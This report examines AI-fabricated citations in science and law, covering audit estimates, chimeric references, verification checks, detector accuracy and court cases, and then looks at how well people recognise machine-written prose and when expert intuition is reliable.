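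Linardon's test of GPT-4o fits this explanation. The model invented 6% of its references on major depression, which researchers have studied heavily, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. In the audit led by Zhenyue Zhao, Yin and colleagues examined invented references on arXiv, a large server for preprints in mathematics, physics and computer science. The real researchers named in those references had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This also fits the explanation, because a model is likely to produce names that occur often in its training text.

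In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) counted 732 references across six studies of the first versions of ChatGPT, and 51% were fabricated. Linardon found that 20% of GPT-4o's references were fabricated overall, but the studies asked about different subjects, so the drop is only a rough sign of improvement. Many AI systems now search the web before they answer, which should help, but a search can also turn up pages that cite the invented work, as Tay found.

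An author can also start from a real paper and end up with a false reference. The board of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, suggested that some authors had given a model a partial description of a source and asked it for a formatted reference (statement to Goldman, 2026, in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

### Taking a reference apart

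In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models and traced several invented references to the real works they resemble. One of the invented references credits a method called REPE to a nonexistent paper.

| Part | Invented reference | Real paper on REPE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", with a subtitle about the two kinds of alignment |
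| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Venue | Main proceedings of EMNLP, a language-technology conference | Short papers of ACL, another conference in the same field |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 |
| Identifier | A DOI with the right prefix for the venue | A different DOI |

Only the year in the citation is right, but every part is plausible. A reader who knows the field may recognise the method's name and both conferences. İlter calls such combinations *chimeric references*.

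Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 hallucinated citations from papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Sixty-six were wholly invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details. One of these credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with a paper on predicting ad clicks, combining the title of one real paper with the authors, year and venue of another. Four citations had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, and one paired a plausible title with an author who may be a real specialist. The remaining two were unfinished, including one that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".

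All 100 cases come from GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, and its employees had already judged them to be hallucinations. Ansari then classified the cases alone. Ansari reports that every case combined at least two kinds of failure, but this result was almost guaranteed because the coding procedure gave every case a primary and a secondary category.

Wholly invented references are also hard to distinguish from corrupted ones. Ansari classified a reference to "Mineclip" as invented, with an identifier that belongs to another paper. In an update to GPTZero's post, the authors who had cited it explained that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper with the same first author, so the reference was a badly garbled version of a real one.

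Ansari suggests that models sometimes learn invented references from published papers. The evidence is a false reference that appears in both a NeurIPS paper on a method called NFL-BA and an earlier preprint. But the preprint is also about NFL-BA and has nearly the same title, so it looks like an earlier version of the same work. The authors probably carried the reference over from their own draft.

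Other collections contain a larger share of mixtures. In *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 of the 30 confirmed references had a real title with at least some false author names, and nine of İlter's 13 were mixtures. The search method affects these proportions. The computing-education researchers looked for references whose titles matched a real paper but whose authors did not, so they were likely to find mixtures. A search only for titles that match no real paper would miss many of them.

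### Four checks, in order

The quickest check is to follow the identifier, if there is one, and compare the title it leads to with the title in the reference. İlter's program accepts a reference if the two titles are at least 85% similar and marks a mismatch if the similarity is below 50%. Programs need some tolerance because authors make typing errors. A common measure of similarity is

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one title into the other) / (length of the longer title),

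where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Deep leaning" is one edit away from "Deep learning", which has 13 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/13, or 92%.

If the identifier is missing or leads elsewhere, the checker next searches for the title in several catalogues. A failed search is weaker evidence of invention than it seems, because catalogues lack many theses, workshop papers and reports. İlter's program distinguishes titles it searched for and did not find from titles it could not check because a catalogue did not respond.

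The third check compares the authors listed in the reference with those on the record. This is needed because a title and an identifier can both lead to a real work that the reference misdescribes. One reference in İlter's sample had the correct arXiv identifier for Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, but its author list was invented and its title included the extra words "with GPT-4".

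But a mismatch in authors is often an ordinary human error. *Testing Our Foundations* reports 225 references with faulty author lists, most of which were missing some names. One listed four of a paper's six authors. At most 30 of the 225 were hallucinated.

A program, or someone with no training in the field, can do these three checks. Only the fourth, whether the work supports the claim, requires someone to read the work. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis suggests that authors embed the official record for each DOI in their papers so that software can compare it with the printed reference, but acknowledges that this would not replace the fourth check.

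Yin and colleagues think citations of real works that don't support the claim are more common than citations of invented works, and harder to detect. Human authors made this mistake long before chatbots. *Testing Our Foundations* mentions a 2021 study that examined papers citing research on pass rates in programming courses and found that authors had sometimes misrepresented its conclusions.

People also find invented references by accident. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who specialises in exposing fabricated papers, told Naddaf and Quill that Google Scholar had alerted him to a citation of his work in a dental journal. He did not recognise the reference, which resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021. Cabanac did not have to search a catalogue, but this works only if the reference names a real person who sees it.

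### How many there are

In the largest audit, Yin and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, without deciding which individual references were invented. The papers came from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social-science server SSRN, and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The team first looked up each title in an index built from two large catalogues, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, and re-extracted badly parsed titles. The team searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that were still unmatched.

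The references that still had no match included many real works, because catalogues are incomplete and software misreads titles. But such errors also occurred before ChatGPT. Yin and colleagues therefore used the earlier rate of unmatched references as a baseline and treated the increase as an estimate of hallucination:

invented references ≈ (current unmatched rate − earlier unmatched rate) × number of references.

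They estimated the two rates with a regression. The excess began its steepest rise in mid-2024, and by August 2025 it had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They put the total for 2025 at 146,932 invented references.

The total of 146,932 references is an estimate, not a count of references found individually. The data end in August, and the total assumes that the trend continued until December. About 64% of the August estimate comes from PubMed Central. The sample from that archive contains roughly 270,000 references a month, and 0.27% of those would be about 730, so the published figure of 8,140 seems to be an extrapolation from the sample to the whole archive.

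The method also assumes that the rate of ordinary errors would have stayed the same without AI, so the estimate would be too high if authors had begun to cite more works that catalogues lack. Yin and colleagues found that arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44), which makes AI a likely cause of much of the increase. The estimate is also too low in some respects, because the method misses most citations that pair a real title with false authors and counts an invented work as real if Google Scholar lists several papers that cite it.

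In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University that identifies individual fabricated references. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they compared each reference with the record for its identifier. When the two did not match, they searched four catalogues for the title and called the reference fabricated if none had it.

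The team's system flagged 4,046 references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 two years later. For early 2026, of which the audit covered seven weeks, it was one in 277, the rate Retraction Watch reported. About 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, so several hundred of the 4,046 may be genuine. The team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed, as Practical Neurology notes.

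Both audits include papers from PubMed Central, but their rates of fabricated references differ by a factor of about twenty. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. They checked an average of 39 references per paper, so their rate was about 0.013% of references, compared with 0.27% in the other audit.

HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) probably contains part of the explanation. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. Publishers often add these identifiers by matching references to PubMed's records, and an invented work usually has no record to match, so the excluded references may contain most of the fabrications. The other audit includes such references but could also count some real works as invented, so the true rate is probably between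 the two audits' figures.

Conference audits usually report the share of papers with invented references, which is much higher than the share of references that are invented. If one reference in 1,000 were invented and the invented ones were spread at random, about 4% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the language-technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They confirmed at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). They searched only for references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, so the true numbers are higher.

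Estimates differ widely even for a single conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists the 100 citations that Ansari later classified. They come from 53 of the 4,841 papers GPTZero scanned, or 1.1%. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their own program, RefChecker, and estimate in *Phantom References* that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers, or about 260, contains at least two invented citations.

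| Audit | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yin and colleagues | Increase in titles that no catalogue has | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | Missing titles among references with a PubMed identifier | 0.22% of papers, 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Missing works that people confirmed by hand | 2.59% of papers, 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | At least two missing works or badly wrong author lists | About 5% of NeurIPS papers, 2025 |
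| GPTZero (vendor) | Probable AI errors that its staff confirmed | 1.1% of NeurIPS papers, 2025 |

Russinovich and colleagues ignore wrong years and venues but count large errors in the author list. They call their cases "likely" hallucinations. GPTZero says it found hundreds of hallucinated citations and published 100 of them, so its 1.1% is a minimum. It also says its tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

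Despite these differences, the audits that cover several years all show a sharp rise after 2023, so the trend is better established than any of the rates.

### How they get past reviewers

Conferences and journals have so far stopped only a minority of invented references. Yin and colleagues compared accepted arXiv papers with 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. The rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of invented references, but 78.8% of all invented references were in the accepted papers. Moderators do not normally check references, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults.

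The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. This comparison leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it does not show how many invented references peer review kept out of print. Some of the unmatched references may also have been real works, correctly kept. Still, peer review and editing evidently removed few invented references from the papers that journals published.

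This is unsurprising given the reviewers' workload, since NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. The conference had told reviewers to flag hallucinations, but a citation with the placeholder author name "Firstname Lastname" still got through. Reviewers who miss most of the errors planted in a manuscript's main text are unlikely to look up dozens of references.

Most affected papers also have few invented references. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had one or two. A reviewer who recognises most of the works in a list may reasonably assume that the unfamiliar ones are real too. Extreme cases are easier to spot. In one, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were invented. All 18 were about the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists.

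Publishers rarely correct invented citations after publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Other papers were already citing some of the invented works.

### What automatic checkers get wrong

Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of checking a paper's references with software at about four cents in one scan of a whole conference. At that price, checking all 21,575 NeurIPS submissions would cost less than $900. Most of the expense comes afterwards, when people examine what the software has flagged.

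Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 faulty. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Sound references flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
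| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its warnings did not help identify faulty references in this test. It is built for papers in the ACL format, which may explain the poor result. RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, but at its false-alarm rate it would wrongly flag about 25 of every 50 sound references.

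The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. "Faulty" also included real works with a wrong DOI or venue, so the results do not directly measure how well the programs detect invented works. The audit by Russinovich and colleagues used a narrower definition and searched the web again for unresolved cases, which should have removed many false alarms. But both show why an unchecked warning should not count as a finding.

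The first version of İlter's paper, in January 2026, reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 surveys led nowhere. After a reader asked about the numbers, İlter rechecked the data and found that the program had caused most of the problem. It read references from PDF files in which spaces had disappeared, so it attached the next words to a DOI and then reported that the DOI did not work. It also treated fragments of tables as references and extracted no references from 16 of the papers.

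The first version had classified 939 citations as phantoms. İlter matched 731 of them to entries in the authors' own source files, and none of these was invented. The second version read all the references from the source files and found 13 invented ones among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. The first version had overstated the rate more than a hundredfold and missed all 13.

The improved program's first pass picked out 49 references as candidates, but only five were invented. It labelled the other eight inventions as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. An automatic comparison of authors exposed only two of the nine chimeric references, mostly because the altered titles no longer led to the real works. İlter found the rest by going through the entries with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. No second person checked the verdicts, and 280 of the 326 relied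 on records the program had found and general knowledge, not a separate search.

Catalogues can also be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 apparent author errors by hand, and in 229 of them the printed reference was correct and the publisher's database had recorded it incorrectly. A program that treated the database as correct would count these as author errors.

A paper with several flagged references is more likely to contain an invented one than a paper with a single flag. Sakai and colleagues checked 2,256 papers with one flag and confirmed an invented reference in 5.45% of them, compared with 60.7% of papers with four flags. If each flag had an independent 5.45% chance of being right, only about 20% of papers with four flags would contain a confirmed invention. The rest of the increase suggests that invented references cluster in particular papers. A conference could therefore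 check papers with several flags first, but it would miss many cases if it stopped there, because papers with one or two flags accounted for 199 of the 295 that the team confirmed.

### Penalties

Conferences have begun to reject papers over invented references. During the final checks before its 2026 meeting, ACL found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works. Software had flagged the references, and senior programme committee members confirmed that the works did not exist. The chairs rejected the papers, although some authors might already have booked travel. ACL's executive later decided that the authors would have to use the normal resubmission process.

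ICLR, another machine-learning conference, also rejects papers with hallucinated references. Its 2026 policy lets the organisers use detection software to select papers for closer inspection, but they act only if a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence. GPTZero's chief executive says the conference has since hired the company to check submissions, so GPTZero has a financial interest in how serious the problem looks. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references.

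Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an author may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. ACL's chairs answer that authors must check every source, whatever tool they used. That standard seems fair when the cited work does not exist, since a short search would have shown this. It is harsher on someone who read a real paper but whose software garbled the author list.

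NeurIPS's board argues that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. Spinellis goes further, arguing that if removing a reference makes no difference to a paper, it was probably there for show, so conferences should ask for fewer references and require each to support a specific claim. Shorter lists would also leave reviewers more time for the fourth check.

### Court filings

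In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case from 2023, the passenger's lawyers cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers noticed the problem when they couldn't find the decisions. The judge ordered copies, and the passenger's lawyers filed what they took to be the texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had invented too. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

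The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material, most of it invented citations. It contained more than 500 cases by the end of 2025 and has grown since. Large firms have also filed such material. In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, had acknowledged AI hallucinations in a court filing.

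Yin and colleagues expect invented material to be more common and harder to detect in legal filings than in science, because the law lacks comparable tools for verification. This is doubtful for citations, because lawyers have extensive databases of past decisions and the opposing side has a strong reason to look up anything that hurts its case. A peer reviewer gains nothing by discovering that a reference does not exist. But the opposing side may not check citations if it doesn't contest the case or cannot afford a lawyer. Charlotin's database omits invented citations that no court noticed.

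### How many references to check

A reviewer without reliable software can check a random sample. Suppose a paper has 50 references and two are invented. If the reviewer checks *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one invented reference is

1 − (50 − n)(49 − n) / (50 × 49).

The fraction is the chance that the reviewer checked neither of the two invented references. The table also gives the results for papers with one and five invented references. All these results depend on the reviewer recognising every invented reference in the sample.

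| References checked | One invented | Two invented | Five invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% | 19% | 42% |
| 10 | 20% | 36% | 69% |
| 25 | 50% | 76% | 97% |
| 35 | 70% | 91% | 99.9% |

Checking five or ten references will often catch a paper with many invented ones, but most affected papers have only one or two. If a list of 50 references contains two invented ones, a reviewer would have to check 39 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who checks 25 has only a 24% chance of finding both. A spot check is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether a list needs a full check, but finding no invented references in a small sample is weak evidence that the list has none.

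The sample of citations to check should be random, or at least include unfamiliar works. Reviewers who look up only the papers they know will mostly confirm that real papers exist.

For the first three checks, sampling makes sense mainly when no software is available, since a program can go through all 50 references and leave a person to examine the warnings. The fourth check takes far longer per reference, but the same arithmetic applies. If two of the 50 works do not support the claims attached to them, a reviewer who reads ten at random has a 36% chance of reading at least one of the two. Starting with the few references that the paper's main conclusion depends on is usually better.

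## Recognising machine-written prose

Readers can use a catalogue to check whether a cited work exists, but to judge whether a language model wrote a text, they often have only cues in its style. Most people do little better than chance at this. A few people who work with language models every day identified text from the models of late 2024 almost perfectly.

### How style identifies a writer

Forensic linguists, who advise courts on disputed texts, assume that each person has an *idiolect*, a fairly stable and distinctive way of using language. A single habit seldom identifies anyone, but a combination can. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, gives the example of the Unabomber, who sent mail bombs in the United States and wrote a manifesto. Twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", connected the manifesto to the writings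 of Ted Kaczynski, because hardly anyone else would use all twelve.

Other linguists count very common words such as "the", "of" and "but", because writers choose them with little thought and find them hard to disguise. In a method called Burrows' Delta, the linguist converts each word's frequency into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for a set of comparison texts. The distance between the questioned text and a candidate's known writing is then

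Delta = (1/n) Σ |z(word in questioned text) − z(word in candidate's writing)|,

where the sum runs over the *n* words counted. Suppose the z-score for "but" is 1.0 in the questioned text, 0.8 in Anna's writing and −0.5 in Ben's. That word contributes 0.2 to Anna's distance and 1.5 to Ben's. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match, but the real author may not be among the candidates.

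These methods work because a stranger is unlikely to share a whole set of someone's habits. A language model that has seen samples of a person's writing can copy some of those habits, so a match becomes weaker evidence of authorship, as it does when a forger imitates a signature. People can also hide their own habits by having a model rewrite their messages.

Mikros found that GPT-4o's imitations of an author resembled one another but remained distinguishable from the author's real work. He also cites a Japanese study in which a later OpenAI model, o1, came closer to human writing than GPT-4o did, so the gap may have narrowed further since.

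However, personal style has not disappeared. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the model had no web access or list of candidates. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them, probably using their content as well as their style. The reviewers wrote before ChatGPT existed, so the result is weaker evidence about people who now draft with a model.

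### Readers who use language models every day

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle, length and publication name. The freelancers read the articles in rounds of 60, without training or feedback.

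Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.1). Their average confidence was still 4.0 out of 5. Five others often used such models for editing, copywriting or creative writing. In the same round, they caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.3). Only these five read the articles in the remaining rounds, and the averages in the table come from their individual scores.

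| Source of the AI articles | Average hit rate | Average false-alarm rate | Caught by majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 30 of 30 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 29 of 30 |
| o1-pro, "humanised" | 74.0% | 7.3% | 30 of 30 |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles and never called a human article AI-written. For the "humanised" round, the researchers compiled a guidebook from the cues the five readers said they used, then told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone who followed it. The majority still caught all 30, but one of the five readers caught none. That reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both freely.

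The vote stayed reliable because the readers used different cues. One watched for stock names (63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah), and another checked whether the quotations sounded like real speech. Of the readers' explanations, 53% mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", and 36% mentioned sentence structure, such as lists of three. The readers also noticed faultless grammar, a lack of surprise or humour, and vaguely optimistic endings. The people who rarely used language models often looked for the wrong things, attributing fancy words and a neutral tone to AI and expecting humans to make fewer grammatical mistakes than a model.

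Five readers are enough to show that such skill exists, but not how common it is. The researchers found the first reader because that person did well, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. All five also worked with prose, so part of their advantage may come from being good editors. The vote produced no false alarms in 150 human articles, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%.

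### Reviewers who could not tell

Journal reviewers have done much worse. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had three newer models write an abstract for each of 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists then read the 45 AI abstracts and the 15 originals in mixed order. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and wrongly attributed 37.6% of the human ones to AI, a d′ of only about 0.3.

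The urologists recognised 56.8% of the abstracts by GPT-5.5, 50.9% of those by Gemini 3 Flash and 40.0% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They judged Claude's abstracts to be human 60.0% of the time, almost as often as the real ones (62.4%). They agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, and their confidence did not predict whether they were right. Some of the real abstracts they judged to be machine-written may have been written with AI, since the originals date from 2025 and 2026 and their authors could have used it without saying so.

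Earlier tests had mixed results. Hack and colleagues report that reviewers in Gao, Howard and colleagues' *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (2023) recognised 68% of ChatGPT's abstracts, while reviewers in an essay contest run by the journal *Stroke* were right 50% of the time. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

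A longer text does not always help readers recognise machine-written prose. *Artificial Intelligence as Author* (Sharma, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o invented data on nearly 1,000 cardiac arrest patients and wrote a complete paper about them. Fourteen experienced reviewers read the paper after being warned that AI might have written it, and 11 did not recognise that it had. Four of the 14 recommended accepting it after minor revisions. The test used only this one manuscript, so it does not measure how often reviewers mistake human writing for a machine's.

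### Why subject knowledge helps so little

Experience with machine-written prose best explains the gap between the freelancers and the reviewers. A urologist knows whether a claim about kidney stones is plausible, but this knowledge could hardly help tell the four abstracts of each study apart, because they all described the same research. The freelancers had little special knowledge of the articles' subjects, but they had spent many hours working on text that they knew came from a model.

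People can also learn some of this skill quickly. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts and tried to pick out the AI text in each pair. Those told after each pair whether they were right improved significantly, and their confidence became more realistic. Many had started with wrong ideas about AI text, such as expecting its style to be rigid.

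Other evidence is less encouraging. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) mentions training that raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, only to about 55%. In *TURING* (2026), Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. The participants were right about 59% of the time and hardly improved as they judged more texts. Seeing a lot of AI text probably doesn't teach readers to recognise it unless they also know which texts are AI-written.

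Subject knowledge may still help a little. In *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, seven of 13 reviewers identified the AI-written abstract on a familiar topic, compared with four on the least familiar one. With so few reviewers, the difference could be due to chance. The reviewers did better when they could also see the introduction and reference list, identifying about two in three AI texts.

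The freelancers also had easier material. A magazine article has quotations, jokes and an ending that a model can get wrong, while an abstract is short and follows a formula. Hack and colleagues used newer models, too. A fairer comparison would give the same abstracts to urologists who edit AI text every day and to urologists who don't.

### Wikipedia's list of signs

Wikipedia's advice page Signs of AI writing lists the cues its volunteers use. The page is by WikiProject AI Cleanup, which has tracked AI-generated text on the site since late 2023, according to The Decoder. It quotes real edits, including one that exaggerated the importance of the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute by calling it "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics". Other signs are vague appeals to "experts", "serves as" where "is" would do, and closing sections about challenges and future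 prospects.

Editors are supposed to look more closely when they see these signs. English Wikipedia has allowed speedy deletion of unreviewed AI-generated pages since August 2025, but only the most objective signs count, and style alone is not enough. The page also advises against just tidying the wording, because this hides the signs and leaves any deeper problems in place.

The page is wrong about how often expert users make false accusations, because that depends on what share of the pages they check are AI-written. Citing Russell and colleagues, it says that expert users who are right about 90% of the time and tag ten pages as AI-generated have probably made one false accusation. With the five readers' average scores from the first round, about 3% of accusations would be wrong if half the pages were AI-written, and about 40% if only 5% were.

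### How long the cues last

Individual cues can go out of date within a year or two. ChatGPT overused "delve" in 2023 and early 2024 but used it much less by 2025. The Wikipedia page lists 19 typical words for the GPT-4 period, 12 for the GPT-4o period and four for the GPT-5 period, although it adds that newer models overuse phrases about media coverage.

A cue can even reverse its meaning. The readers in the study by Russell and colleagues took dashes as a sign of a human writer because they thought AI text avoided them. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* now counts the em dash among the marks that AI favours. In its sample of 490,000 web pages, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 11.2 at the start of 2026. The use of typical AI vocabulary more than doubled over the same period, with a small dip in the latest half-year.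 That dip may mean little, since the same words also dipped in 2024 and then became more common again. If people are picking up these habits from AI text, readers who rely on the cues will also mistake more human writing for AI writing.

Developers and users can deliberately remove cues. The 2025 study *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* tested *fine-tuning*, or training a model further on selected texts. It found that readers with graduate training in creative writing liked a passage less when software rated it more likely to be AI-written. Stylistic features, especially clichés, accounted for 16% of this effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards.

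Prompting alone can make machine-written text harder to detect. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave three 2026 models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Three commercial detection programs missed 10% to 18% of these imitations, compared with at most 1% of texts written from a basic prompt. For scientific prose, they missed about a quarter or more of the imitations. Human writers also adapt when they know their work will be checked for AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared texts by writers who had been warned of such a check with texts by writers who had not, and picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time.

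Newer models still have recognisable styles when nobody tries to hide them. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the company behind each text, and it was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. So the prose still contains plenty of cues, even if most human readers do not notice them. People with enough practice might learn the new cues, but the freelancers' scores from late 2024 do not show how well those freelancers would do today.

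An editor who suspects a reporter of using AI can compare the article with the reporter's older work or ask for the document's editing history, according to the Reuters Institute. Handwriting examiners similarly compare a document with known samples, and historians trace its provenance. The older work is useful only if the reporter wrote it without AI, which becomes harder to establish every year.

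### Machine-written does not mean wrong

Even a reviewer who could always tell whether a machine wrote a text would not know from that whether its content was true. The models in the urology test were told to use only findings from the real papers, so a reviewer who recognised and rejected all 45 of their abstracts could have rejected 45 accurate summaries.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had 1,054 people rate news items separately on whether a machine wrote them and whether they were legitimate. On average, participants rated human-written and machine-written items about the same on authorship. However, about 98% of the items were machine-written, so the study is weak evidence about how readers judge human text. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their readers seldom used it as a cue.

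When reviewers already know that an AI system produced the work they are checking, a stock phrase is useful to them only if it leads them to a mistake. One Wikipedia edit added the claim that news coverage of incidents near an Adelaide pancake restaurant underscored "its role as a well-known late-night venue". The reference for that sentence did not exist, and an editor who removed only the stock phrase would have left the invented reference in the article.

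## When expertise makes a reliable detector

Years of experience did not predict how accurate handwriting examiners were or how highly editors rated peer reviewers' reports. But a few freelancers who worked with AI text every day recognised it almost perfectly. Practice evidently improves skill at some tasks, while at others it mostly increases confidence.

### Regular cues and honest feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why some experts' intuitions are reliable and others' are not. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had spent his studying experts he admired, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their view, intuition is a form of recognition in which a cue calls up something the expert has learned. It is therefore trustworthy only if the situation contains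 cues that regularly go with the right answer and the expert has had enough chance to learn them through practice and good feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Interviewers identified the cues by taking the nurses through particular cases, and some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature. Kahneman's own early work did not meet the first condition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each of them. He continued to feel this way even after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

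Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a knack for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the patients and then counting their illnesses as correct predictions.

They also warn against relying on an expert's confidence, which often reflects how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. Confidence is especially misleading with fluent fabrications, because a competent forger makes the details consistent.

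Kahneman and Klein's conditions can also be applied to document examination, philology and peer review, which they do not discuss. A document examiner has some regular cues, since a person copying a signature usually writes more slowly than its owner. But casework provides poor feedback. Examiners seldom learn who really signed, and they can learn little from a conviction, because the jury may have relied on their testimony. Treating a conviction as confirmation would be close to the physician's mistake. Training exercises and test programmes do have known answers, so we would expect training to matter more than years in the job. Hicklin and colleagues found this pattern.

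Philologists read genuine texts constantly and can check their understanding of a word or an ending against many other texts. They have far less practice with modern forgeries, which scholars rarely expose, often only years later. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill *fractionated expertise* and consider it normal in a profession. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. Roger Bagnall's first opinion of the *Gospel of Jesus' Wife* is another example. He knew ancient papyri extremely well, but his judgment also depended on what a modern forger could do, which he had had little opportunity to learn.

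Peer reviewers do worst by this standard. They rarely find out which flaws they missed, and even with perfect feedback they could not learn to detect fabricated data that leave no sign in the manuscript.

The two conditions concern intuition, however. Andrew Bernhard compared the fragment with an online edition and showed that they shared a typing error. He did not need years of feedback on forged papyri to do this.

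### How well examiners know what is rare

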